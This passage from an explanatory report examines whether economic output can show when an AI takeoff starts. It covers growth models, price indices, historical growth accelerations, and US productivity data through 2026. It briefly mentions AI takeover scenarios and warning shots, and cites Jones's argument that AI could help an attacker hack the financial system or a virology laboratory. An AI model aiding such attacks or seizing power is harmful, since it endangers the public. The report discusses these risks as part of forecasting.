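This would raise the level of GDP once, not every year. If it happened worldwide over ten years, annual growth would rise from the 3.1% forecast for 2026 to about 4.9%, just below the 5% that Davidson uses to mark the start of an impact takeoff. For output to double, AI would have to automate tasks making up 80% of GDP at an elasticity of 0.3, or 94% at an elasticity of 0.2.

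The calculation holds the output of all other tasks constant. Total output would be higher if the people whose work AI takes over moved into the remaining jobs, or if AI helped people do those jobs better. The elasticity is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and treat them as upper limits for their own parameter. They also point to computers, which became vastly cheaper and more powerful, yet the share of American business income that pays for them rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%. That fits an elasticity below 1, but the evidence comes from machines that people had to direct, and future AI may need less direction.

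Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, which in turn allow more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the entire economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates slowly at first, and the explosion occurs only when machines take over the last of the bottleneck tasks, so output is among the last things to change in this model.

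Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the remaining work. The post predicts robots capable of general human labour around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case it takes from Jones. This forecast depends on progress in language and reasoning carrying over to physical work, which the post mostly asserts without demonstrating. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead that new ideas in the model improve all tasks generically, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to work on whatever was holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it can't represent a feedback loop in AI research, and it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow quickly. Coey concedes that such additions are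 far easier to suggest than to build.

A working paper by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, shows how much the assumptions matter. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. At that rate, GDP would rise by 19% in about fifteen months. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows that economists have not established 19% as a ceiling.

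Bottlenecks also support Kokotajlo's argument about different delays. In an essay with the same title as his slides, Jones argues that bottlenecks slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. The economy gains little until AI has strengthened nearly every link in a chain, whereas an attacker only has to break one. An AI that excelled only at software could help an attacker hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even though software that cost nothing would add only about 2% to GDP.

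### Prices and free goods

The way statisticians adjust for prices can also hide how far a technology has advanced. Suppose people spend $100 on reports and $100 on meals. AI then makes reports ten times cheaper, while the price of meals and total spending stay the same. The original basket now costs $110, so $200 buys 1.82 times as much of it. If reports instead become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs $100.01 and $200 buys almost exactly twice as much. Reports are a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but output is only 10% higher, because meals account for nearly all of the basket's price in both cases.

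The example assumes that people keep buying reports and meals in equal quantities. In practice, statistical agencies update the weights in their indices as spending changes. If people kept spending half their money on reports, an index with continuously updated weights would show output rising about 3.2-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. Measured output barely responds to further progress only when the goods that become cheaper also lose their share of spending. Computers' share of income has fallen, so the concern is reasonable, but it is largely the bottleneck problem in another form and doesn't show that the statistics are wrong.

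A column in the Gulf Times, *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, argues that the more powerful a technology is, the faster it disappears from measured GDP. One reason is that much economic activity is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit find every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage. GDP arguably should show no benefit in this case, since nobody is better off. But AI used in contests between governments or armies could determine who holds power without adding anything to output.

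The column's other reason is that AI may provide enormous benefits almost for free. Its example is a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, made in 2070 by automated factories that run on cheap fusion power. The drug would sell for next to nothing, so its sales would add almost nothing to world GDP. Its indirect effects would be easier to detect, because healthy people can work for longer and use the money they save on medical care for other things. The column also cites the economist Martin Feldstein's observation that the telecoms sector's share of GDP hardly changed while smartphones became far more powerful than the largest computers of the 1960s.

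Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists proposed GDP-B, with the B standing for benefits, to supplement GDP by counting what it leaves out. Researchers offer people money to give up a free service for, say, a month, and use the amounts they accept to estimate what the service is worth to them. If 100 million Americans each required $20 a month to give up a free chatbot, GDP-B would include $24 billion a year that GDP misses. That is less than 0.1% of American GDP, so free services would have to be worth far more than this for GDP to miss a takeoff by leaving them out. The surveys also measure only what users gain, so they wouldn't detect an AI that gave its owner military power or was speeding up AI research inside a company.

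### Where output still helps

Output has practical advantages over other markers of a takeoff. Statistical agencies publish it regularly, and AI companies can't easily fake it. It also covers the whole economy, so nobody has to guess in advance which industries AI will change. If the main question is whether AI makes people richer, output measures that much more directly than a test score does.

Kokotajlo's five conditions lack this precision. Two people who agree about every recent event could disagree about whether the world is strange enough, or whether a particular accident was a warning shot. He conceded this, but he preferred trying to make a relevant definition precise to accepting a precise one that misses the point. He also hoped for better proxies than output, but until someone finds them, his conditions are more useful for describing a takeoff than for identifying when it began.

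Slow adoption and temporary bottlenecks only delay the rise in growth, and once it happens, economists can look back for the start. GDP may permanently leave out some benefits of free goods, but it would almost certainly still reflect a doubling of factories and robots every few years. A permanent bottleneck is a more serious problem for Christiano's test, because AI could then do all cognitive work without output ever doubling in four years.

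Economic output is unreliable as a first signal of takeoff because AI's political or military effects could come before its economic ones. Historians might still use later growth figures to date the takeoff, but that would be too late for anyone who had hoped to act on it.

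## How earlier growth accelerations were dated

Economists have tried to work out when growth sped up in the past, both in the world economy and in single countries. An acceleration can go on for a long time before anyone can be sure of it, and experts can still disagree widely about its date centuries later.

### The Industrial Revolution

Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, but world output began to grow clearly faster only around 1850. No government kept regular national accounts at the time, so all growth rates for the period are modern reconstructions from patchy records.

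Growth may already have been unusual before 1760. When Kokotajlo compared an AI takeover with the European conquests, he assumed that the world economy still looked ordinary in 1700. Christiano objected that European growth was "already pretty crazy" by then. Using historical estimates from the Maddison Project, he calculated that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820.

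Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output that show growth of 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700, but also 0.47% between 1300 and 1350. He argued that until about 1700 an observer could have explained fast growth as noise and recovery from disasters. Christiano answered that even 0.14% a year is a lot if it lasts. It doubles a population in 500 years, and from 5000 BC to AD 1000 it would have multiplied the world's population more than 4,000 times, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. Christiano's case is stronger, but it rests on averages over five centuries, which nobody alive in 1500 could have calculated.

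Productivity estimates give yet another date. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages are a poor guide to productivity because plagues raised them by making workers scarce, even when workers were no more productive. After adjusting for this, they find no productivity growth before 1600 and steady growth from then on, which puts the start 160 years before the conventional date.

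Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson have been less sure about when growth sped up further. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put productivity growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and much higher afterwards. A later draft (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2023) put it at 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. The current abstract of the working paper (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) puts it at 2% a decade up to 1800 and 5% from 1810 to 1860. The estimated date of the acceleration therefore moved forty years earlier and then back again.

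Growth rates of 2% and 5% a decade are only 0.2% and 0.5% a year, which is tiny by modern standards. Suppose yearly productivity growth fluctuated with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The average over *n* years would then have a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √*n*. The 0.3-point gap between the two rates would take 100 years to reach two standard errors, so the people who lived through the change would not have detected it even with perfect statistics.

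Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute much of the Industrial Revolution's faster output growth to land becoming less important in production, and less of it to faster productivity growth. On their account, the acceleration was therefore larger in output than in productivity.

### The doubling rule in older data

Christiano's doubling rule also works for slower economies. If output doubles in *n* years, one can check whether it had already doubled within 4*n* years before that. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked all of recorded and estimated history this way to see whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented.

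AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, apparently without having doubled earlier in 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts had to extrapolate for the second case. Output had grown by $0.6 billion over the preceding 15,000 years, and at that pace the $1.8 billion of growth needed to double it would have taken 45,000 years.

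The rule nearly failed for the period after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years without having doubled in the previous 1,200. It held because output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this check, but agriculture, which began around 9000 BC, may have been a fast one. These are the two accelerations most often compared with AI, so the historical record supports Christiano's expectation only modestly.

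The data are also very weak. AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong had extended back to one million BC. According to a note from May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the check is "temporarily wrong". Both exceptions date from before 3000 BC, when the estimates are thousands of years apart. Estimates that sparse would not show a boom that doubled output within a century and then collapsed, or a slow doubling just before a fast one.

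### A filter for national accelerations

Annual figures for most countries exist from the 1950s onwards, and with these economists can set stricter rules. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, devised a filter with three conditions. Growth here means the average yearly growth of GDP per head, which they obtained by fitting a trend line. An acceleration begins in year *t* if

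- growth from *t* to *t* + 7 is at least 3.5% a year;
- this is at least 2 percentage points higher than growth from *t* − 7 to *t*;
- GDP per head in year *t* + 7 is at least as high as its highest level in any year up to *t*.

The third condition excludes countries that are only recovering from a slump. Several consecutive years often meet all three conditions, so Hausmann and colleagues chose the year at which putting a kink in the trend line best fits the data.

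The filter identified 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992 in a sample of 110 countries. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in any given decade. Some followed famous reforms, such as China's in 1978, when growth per head rose from 1.7% to 6.7%. Most had no obvious cause, and standard economic and political factors predicted them poorly. The only US case began in 1961, when growth rose from 0.9% to 3.9%.

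The filter requires data for all eight years from *t* to *t* + 7. Economists could have confirmed the American acceleration of 1961 only once they had figures for 1968. If an AI-driven acceleration began in 2023, they would need figures for 2030 and could not confirm it before about 2031. If it began in 2026, they would have to wait until 2034.

A country could also go through a very important change without meeting all three conditions. If American growth per head rose from 1.5% to 3% a year, living standards would double in 23 years instead of 47, but the acceleration would fail two of the conditions. World population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so the world economy would have to grow by roughly 4.5% a year for eight years to reach the threshold of 3.5% per head.

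Even an acceleration that meets the criteria may not last. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of their accelerations beyond the first phase, mostly for another ten years. GDP per head then shrank in 16 of these cases and grew by less than 2% a year in another 16. Nigeria's growth jumped from −1.7% to 7.3% in 1967 and later turned negative. An economist might therefore need close to two decades of data to establish a trend break, which has to be lasting.

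The number of accelerations found depends heavily on the thresholds. In *Takeoffs*, Aizenman and Spiegel (2007) compare the filter with their own definition and a stricter one from the economist William Easterly. All three use GDP per head.

| Definition | Growth before | Growth afterwards | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly | between −0.5% and 0.5% | above 1.5%, permanently | 9 |
| Hausmann and colleagues | any | at least 3.5% for eight years, and up by 2 points | 83 |
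| Aizenman and Spiegel | below 1% for five years | above 3% for at least five years, starting within ten years | 131 |

The samples differ somewhat, but most of the variation comes from how long each study requires growth to last. Only 46% of Aizenman and Spiegel's 131 takeoffs lasted eight years or more, and they call their thresholds "to some extent" arbitrary. If researchers require fewer years of growth, they can identify a takeoff sooner, but they will mistake more temporary booms for takeoffs.

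### The American acceleration of the 1990s

The best-documented recent case is the rise in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Output per hour had grown by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s. Growth slowed to about 1.5% in the 1970s and returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that economists published at the time. The table shows the long-run productivity growth, in per cent a year, that three sources expected at the beginning of selected years.

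| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Economists now place the start of the acceleration around the middle of the 1990s. In early 1997 all three forecasts were no higher than in 1995, and the big upward revision came only in 2000. By 2001 the boom was ending, and two of the three sources later decided that they had raised their forecasts too much. Forecasters were just as slow to recognize the slowdown that began early in the 1970s. In 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers expected growth of 2.8%. It cut this forecast to 2.4% in 1974 and to 1.5% only in 1979.

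The forecasters had good reason to hesitate. Edge and colleagues calculate that the ordinary yearly swings in productivity growth are about as large as the trend shifts economists were trying to detect. Even with data from 1948 to 2003, a statistical test gave a probability of about 10% that a break as clear as the one in the nonfarm figures would appear by chance.

A simple rule reproduces the forecasts well:

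new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

Here λ is the share of each surprise that a forecaster treats as permanent, and Edge and colleagues use 0.115 as their main value. Suppose the true growth trend jumps from 1.5% to 3% and nothing else disturbs productivity. The estimate reaches 1.8% after two years, 2.2% after five and 2.6% after ten. A higher λ would make the estimate adjust faster but produce more false alarms. With λ at 0.115, a single year of 5% growth would still raise the estimate from 1.5% to 1.9% if the trend had not changed.

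Other statistics can shorten the delay. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that productivity figures alone give too little evidence of a change in trend, so they added data on wages and consumption. Over long periods, real pay per hour and consumption per hour worked should grow about as fast as productivity, so an acceleration in all three is more likely to last. Their model assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth state and estimates the probability of each. They calculated that someone using it in the 1990s would have recognised the acceleration within two years.

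Kahn and Rich designed the model when they already knew about the 1990s, so its performance in the next decade is a fairer test. In November 2006, their *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* reported that productivity was still on its high-growth path. For about a year from mid-2005, the model had pointed to a possible slowdown because hourly pay seemed to be growing more slowly, but the warning faded when the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay growth upwards. The warning had been right, however, and *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, dates the slowdown to about 2005 using the same model with many more years of data.

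The model's estimates had caught up by 2007, again after a delay of about two years. That was much shorter than the forecasters' delay, but the model has also given several false signals, mainly around turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. In 2021, for example, the pandemic's large swings in employment briefly made the trend appear to have risen.

### Computers and the J-curve

By the mid-1990s businesses had been buying computers for decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", now known as the Solow paradox. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes an explanation by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve.

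"The Productivity J-Curve" argues that a firm has to redesign its processes, retrain its staff and fix its software before a new technology pays off. This work is investment, but statisticians count little of it as output. Suppose a firm employs 100 people who make 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to reorganising the business. It now makes 90 units with the same 100 people, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are producing something valuable. When the reorganisation is complete, all 100 go back to production and make 120 units. Growth in measured total factor productivity is now overstated, because part of the gain is the return on an investment that the statistics never recorded. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

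Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson find similar delays for older technologies. Steam took nearly 50 years to raise American productivity growth. Productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year for about 25 years after the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, then growth doubled for a decade from 1915. The computer era also had 25 years of slow productivity growth before the acceleration of 1995 to 2005. For AI, they estimated that uncounted investment might have caused total output in 2017 to be understated by 0.55%.

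The J-curve makes weak productivity figures harder to interpret. Productivity would be expected to dip in the early years of a transformative technology, but it would also dip if the technology never paid off. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues try to distinguish the two cases by inferring the value of the hidden investment from share prices, which works only if investors have judged the technology correctly. The start date also depends on the criterion used, since the computer revolution began in the 1970s or earlier if dated by its technology, but in the mid-1990s if dated by its effect on productivity.

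### An explosion without a start

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, thinks that looking for the start of a takeoff is a mistake. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades". He considers AI a continuation of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution, and of engineers' long practice of using software tools to build better ones.

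Karpathy looked for the effect of AI in GDP and couldn't find it. He also couldn't find the effect of earlier technologies he considered transformative, such as computers and mobile phones. The first iPhone had no App Store, and phones spread and gained most of their present uses so gradually that their effect can't be distinguished from the steady growth of GDP. He expects AI to spread in the same way and growth to stay at about 2%.

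Karpathy is probably right about computers over the very long run, since American growth is no faster now than before they existed. But if economists are right to credit computers with the acceleration of the 1990s, which roughly doubled productivity growth and then ended, he is wrong over a single decade. If AI did the same, his curve would look undisturbed in a century, but people at the time would have noticed the acceleration.

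Karpathy's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that growth had changed before, rising from perhaps 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and he thought AI could raise it to 20%. He said that no single invention in 1770 or 1870 explains the earlier rise, so gradual progress is compatible with much faster growth. He also argued that true AGI would differ from the internet or the phone because it would be labour itself, as if billions of people had joined the workforce. Karpathy replied that computers had replaced labour too, and that he was a bit suspicious of the growth records from before the Industrial Revolution. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, calls Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because he seems to deny the premise that AI reaches human level.

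Karpathy agreed with Patel that AI continues a "hyper-exponential" trend, but he also expects the growth rate to stay constant, as it does in exponential growth. These claims are incompatible because the rate keeps rising in hyper-exponential growth.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the hyper-exponential view a precise form. He fits a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it says that

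growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* were zero, growth would be constant. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.7, 9.3, 6.4 and so on. These numbers add up to about 43 years, however many of them there are, so output would become infinite within that time.

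In Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, the median year for this explosion is 2047. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, the model also gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. Roodman doesn't believe that output can become infinite. He suggests that the result may point towards a large increase, most plausibly caused by AI, or that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest and could also collapse.

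Roodman's model doesn't identify a start date. His graph shows the agricultural and industrial revolutions as "gentle undulations" around a single line, with growth accelerating for as long as there have been people. On this view, AI is the latest part of a takeoff that is thousands of years old.

Recent growth doesn't fit the model well. World output doubled in the 23 years to 2000, so under the model the next doubling should have taken about 16 years, but it took 19. Without shocks, the time left before the explosion is 1 ÷ (*B* × growth rate). For an explosion in 2047, growth should have been about 8% in 2025, more than twice the actual 3.5%.

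An earlier version of the same equation failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within that decade and is now below 1% a year.

The slowdown in population growth may also explain why economic growth stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, after world growth had sped up over 10,000 years. For most of those 10,000 years, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer produced extra people. A reader replying to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*,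 Roodman's plain-language account of his work, argues that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point.

Roodman answers that economists lack a good theory of why growth should be constant. The most plausible theory derives constant economic growth from constant population growth, yet America's population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per head kept growing at about the same pace. He therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries is a temporary departure from the older pattern.

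Patel's argument about labour fits the population explanation. If output can buy more AI workers, as it once fed more people, the old feedback resumes and growth can accelerate again. The takeoff would then have a start after all, when AI workers begin to add about as much to the supply of new ideas as extra people once did.

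## American growth and productivity since 2022

American output has grown at about its pre-pandemic pace since 2022, but hours worked have grown much more slowly than before the pandemic. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. Technology companies have also spent so much on data centres that the construction alone raises GDP.

### The latest figures

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA. Gross domestic income, which measures the economy by what people and firms earn, grew at 4.4%, so the strong quarter was probably not a quirk of one data source. Growth over a full year looks ordinary, at about 2.3%, based on annual rates of 0.2%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3% in four successive quarters. MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), a Russian newswire report, gives growth of 2.1% for 2025 and a Federal Reserve forecast of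 2.3% for 2026.

World growth was 3.5% in 2025, and the IMF expected it to slow to 3.1% in 2026. Both figures are well below Davidson's 5% threshold for an impact takeoff.

| United States, growth at an annual rate | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Real gross domestic income | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Consumer spending plus private fixed investment | 4.6% | 5.8% |
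| Output per hour, nonfarm businesses | 2.1% | 3.6% |

BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter growth by 0.7 percentage points in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), and has also raised its estimate for the third quarter by 0.9 points. Brown attributes the third-quarter revision partly to spending on AI and software. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) adds that the change in software came mainly from new estimates of software prices. When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, real investment rises even if companies spent the same amount. Lower prices account for only about a third of the 0.9 points, however, because BEA also raised its estimate of GDP growth before adjusting for inflation, from 5.6% to 6.2%. BEA planned to publish a third estimate for the quarter on 23 December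 2026.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than in the third quarter of 2025, a steadier comparison, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. BLS calculated the quarterly figure before BEA raised its estimate of GDP. If the estimate of hours doesn't change, the quarter's productivity growth should rise by about one percentage point.

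Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. At the faster rate, output per hour doubles in 32 years instead of 47. This is a substantial improvement, but growth is still slower than in the late 1990s, when it was nearly 3% a year.

### Fewer hours or better technology

Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in 2026 that AI's productivity gains had become visible. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes this. It accepts that productivity growth has nearly doubled, from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022, but attributes most of the increase to firms that kept more workers than they needed after the pandemic and later reduced the surplus.

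People who credit AI with the faster growth in American productivity point to the productivity J-curve, in which the gains from a new technology arrive only after years of reorganisation. The faster growth has also lasted several years, which makes it harder to dismiss as noise.

The J-curve explanation fits the timing poorly, though, because the acceleration began at about the time ChatGPT appeared, at the end of 2022, and few firms can have reorganised around generative AI by then. One reply is that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's launch, whereas internet services took roughly 15 years to reach a comparable share of people. However, the J-curve concerns the redesign of companies, which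 is much harder than signing up for a chatbot.

CSIS starts from the fact that output per hour can rise either because firms produce more or because they produce the same amount in fewer hours. Through 2025, annual growth in labour was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed, so labour productivity growth rose by about 1.3 points. If the capital share is 0.4 and capital grows as before, about 0.8 points of this rise appear as total factor productivity growth, and the other 0.5 come from having more equipment per hour of work.

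Capital growth also slowed, which CSIS finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in technology that makes workers more productive. It calculates that the slowdown in labour can account for the entire rise in total factor productivity. This calculation shows that the acceleration came from hours worked, but not why firms needed fewer of them. A firm that replaced staff with AI and sold no more than before would produce the same statistics as an overstaffed firm that cut jobs.

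Surplus labour, which economists call "hoarded" labour, can affect productivity figures. For example, a hypothetical firm employs 100 people in 2019 and makes 100 units. Orders fall to 90 during the pandemic, but the firm expects a quick recovery and keeps everyone, so output per worker falls by 10%. The recovery is slow, and over the next few years the firm doesn't replace ten people who leave. Ninety people now make 90 units, so output per worker has risen by 11% from its low point, back to its 2019 level, without any new technology.

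CSIS thinks the years since 2022 resemble the periods after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when American productivity rose mainly because hours worked fell faster than output. From 1995 to 2000, by contrast, productivity accelerated while output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. In the early period of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year. CSIS rejects a comparison with that period too, because hours were still rising then.

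The comparison is useful but not decisive. Hours worked can grow little despite strong technological progress if fewer people are available to work, for instance because of retirement or immigration restrictions. AI that replaced workers might also reduce hours before it raised output. Computers did not do this on a large scale in the 1990s.

### The evidence from industries

Comparing industries can separate the explanations better than national totals can. If AI caused the acceleration, the industries most exposed to it should have had the largest gains. CSIS tried six measures of exposure, including one based on how people used Anthropic's Claude in roughly two million conversations. None predicted which industries' labour growth slowed most after 2022, or where productivity accelerated up to 2024, the latest year with detailed industry figures.

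CSIS then repeated the comparison using a measure of how many surplus workers each industry had kept through 2021. Industries that had kept more surplus workers later had a larger slowdown in hours. The relationship was statistically significant and remained strong when CSIS controlled for each measure of AI exposure. This is the best evidence for the surplus-labour explanation, because it connects the slowdown to something that happened before ChatGPT existed.

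Part of the relationship could still be a statistical artifact. If data errors overstated an industry's workforce in 2021, the same errors would understate its later growth. The analysis also doesn't cover the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. CSIS acknowledges that AI may have significant effects inside firms that the aggregate data can't yet show. It claims only to rule out effects large enough to change whole industries by 2024.

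The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that is meant to exclude the effect of working the same people and equipment harder. Over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, it grew by 0.07%, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. One year's estimate is not enough to judge a trend over several years, but this one is hard to reconcile with a large gain in efficiency from AI during that year.

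Surplus labour doesn't easily explain the productivity growth since 2019. In the example, the firm's productivity fell and then returned to its starting point. Likewise, if firms across the economy kept surplus workers and then shed them, the effects on productivity should roughly cancel out between the end of 2019 and 2026. But productivity grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in that period than in 2007–2019, and is now almost 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. Surplus labour could explain the whole difference only if firms were overstaffed before the pandemic or are understaffed now.

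AI isn't necessarily the cause of the faster growth. CSIS's figure of 2.4% a year since 2022 and the BLS average of 2.2% since 2019 together suggest that productivity grew by a little under 2% a year between late 2019 and late 2022. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may not cover exactly the same businesses. If it is about right, much of the improvement on the old rate came before generative AI was in wide use.

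### What would separate the explanations

Surplus labour can explain fast productivity growth and weak hiring only until it runs out. If hours grew 1.3 points a year more slowly than before for three years because firms were reducing a surplus, the surplus must have been about 4% of all hours. Every further year of the same pattern would imply a larger surplus. Once the surplus is gone, hours should grow normally again and productivity growth should fall back towards its old rate. If AI is responsible, productivity growth should stay high even when hiring recovers, and output should grow faster.

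Output grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is too short to show a change, especially after a year that began with almost no growth. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 will be a better test because they will show whether the industries that use AI most have started to pull ahead of the others. If they haven't, the adoption delay that CSIS allows for will become a less convincing explanation.

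Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, about half as much as productivity. In Kahn and Rich's model, an acceleration in productivity is more likely to last if pay accelerates too, so slow pay growth is a reason for caution about the recent acceleration. Workers' share of the sector's output also fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI replacing workers could explain the fall, but so could weak hiring or high profits for other reasons.

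In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added an assumption to its baseline that AI would raise output per worker. This is a forecast, so it is not evidence that gains have already arrived. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the labour-driven part of the recent acceleration proved temporary. CSIS equates every 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth with $300 billion of borrowing, so this corresponds to about 0.7 points, or roughly two-thirds of the increase since 2013–2019.

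### How AI enters GDP

AI can also raise GDP without raising anyone's productivity. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Imports have a minus sign because the other items already include them. Suppose an American company buys and installs $100 of servers, of which $80 is imported hardware. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80, so GDP rises by $20. That $20 is the work done in the United States, such as transport and installation. The other $80 adds to the GDP of the countries that made the hardware.

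A large import share is realistic. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but factories in Asia make them, and companies assemble many of the servers abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy found that the dollar value of American server imports, largely from Mexico and Vietnam, was almost twice as high in the first nine months of 2025 as a year earlier.

They also warn that the accounts may understate the American contribution. If $30 of the $80 is Nvidia's profit on the design, statisticians should record that $30 as an export of services, and GDP should rise by $50 instead of $20. But statisticians may not record all of the $30, and they may mistake some servers for short-lived supplies, which don't count as investment.

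Once the servers are running, their services enter GDP in ways that depend on the buyer. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Transaction | Direct effect on American GDP |
|---|---|
| A company installs $100 of servers, including $80 of imports | +$20 |
| Consumers pay $30 for chatbot subscriptions | +$30 |
| A foreign firm pays $10 to use an American data centre | +$10 |
| An AI developer pays $40 for computing power to train a model | +$40 |
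| An American carmaker pays $20 for AI services and makes the same cars | none |

Training a model counts as research and development, which is investment, so it adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the model. When a carmaker buys $20 of AI services from a cloud company, the purchase itself adds nothing, because GDP counts only final goods, in this case the cars. The cloud company's contribution to GDP rises by $20 and the carmaker's falls by $20. GDP rises only if the carmaker then produces more or better cars, or if AI frees some of its workers to produce something elsewhere. Most gains from using AI at work would have to reach GDP this way, and they are hard to trace because they appear in the output of carmakers, banks and law firms.

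GDP is also a gross measure, so it doesn't deduct the value that equipment loses as it ages. If the $100 of servers are worthless after four years, the company loses about $25 a year. Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income, because companies have to replace the equipment so often.

### The estimates for 2025

In early 2025 American investment in computers and software grew faster than it had for decades. Carpinelli and colleagues report that spending on information-processing equipment and software grew at annual rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters, and spending on computers alone at 104%, 62% and 46%. Commentators then gave very different estimates of AI's share of economic growth.

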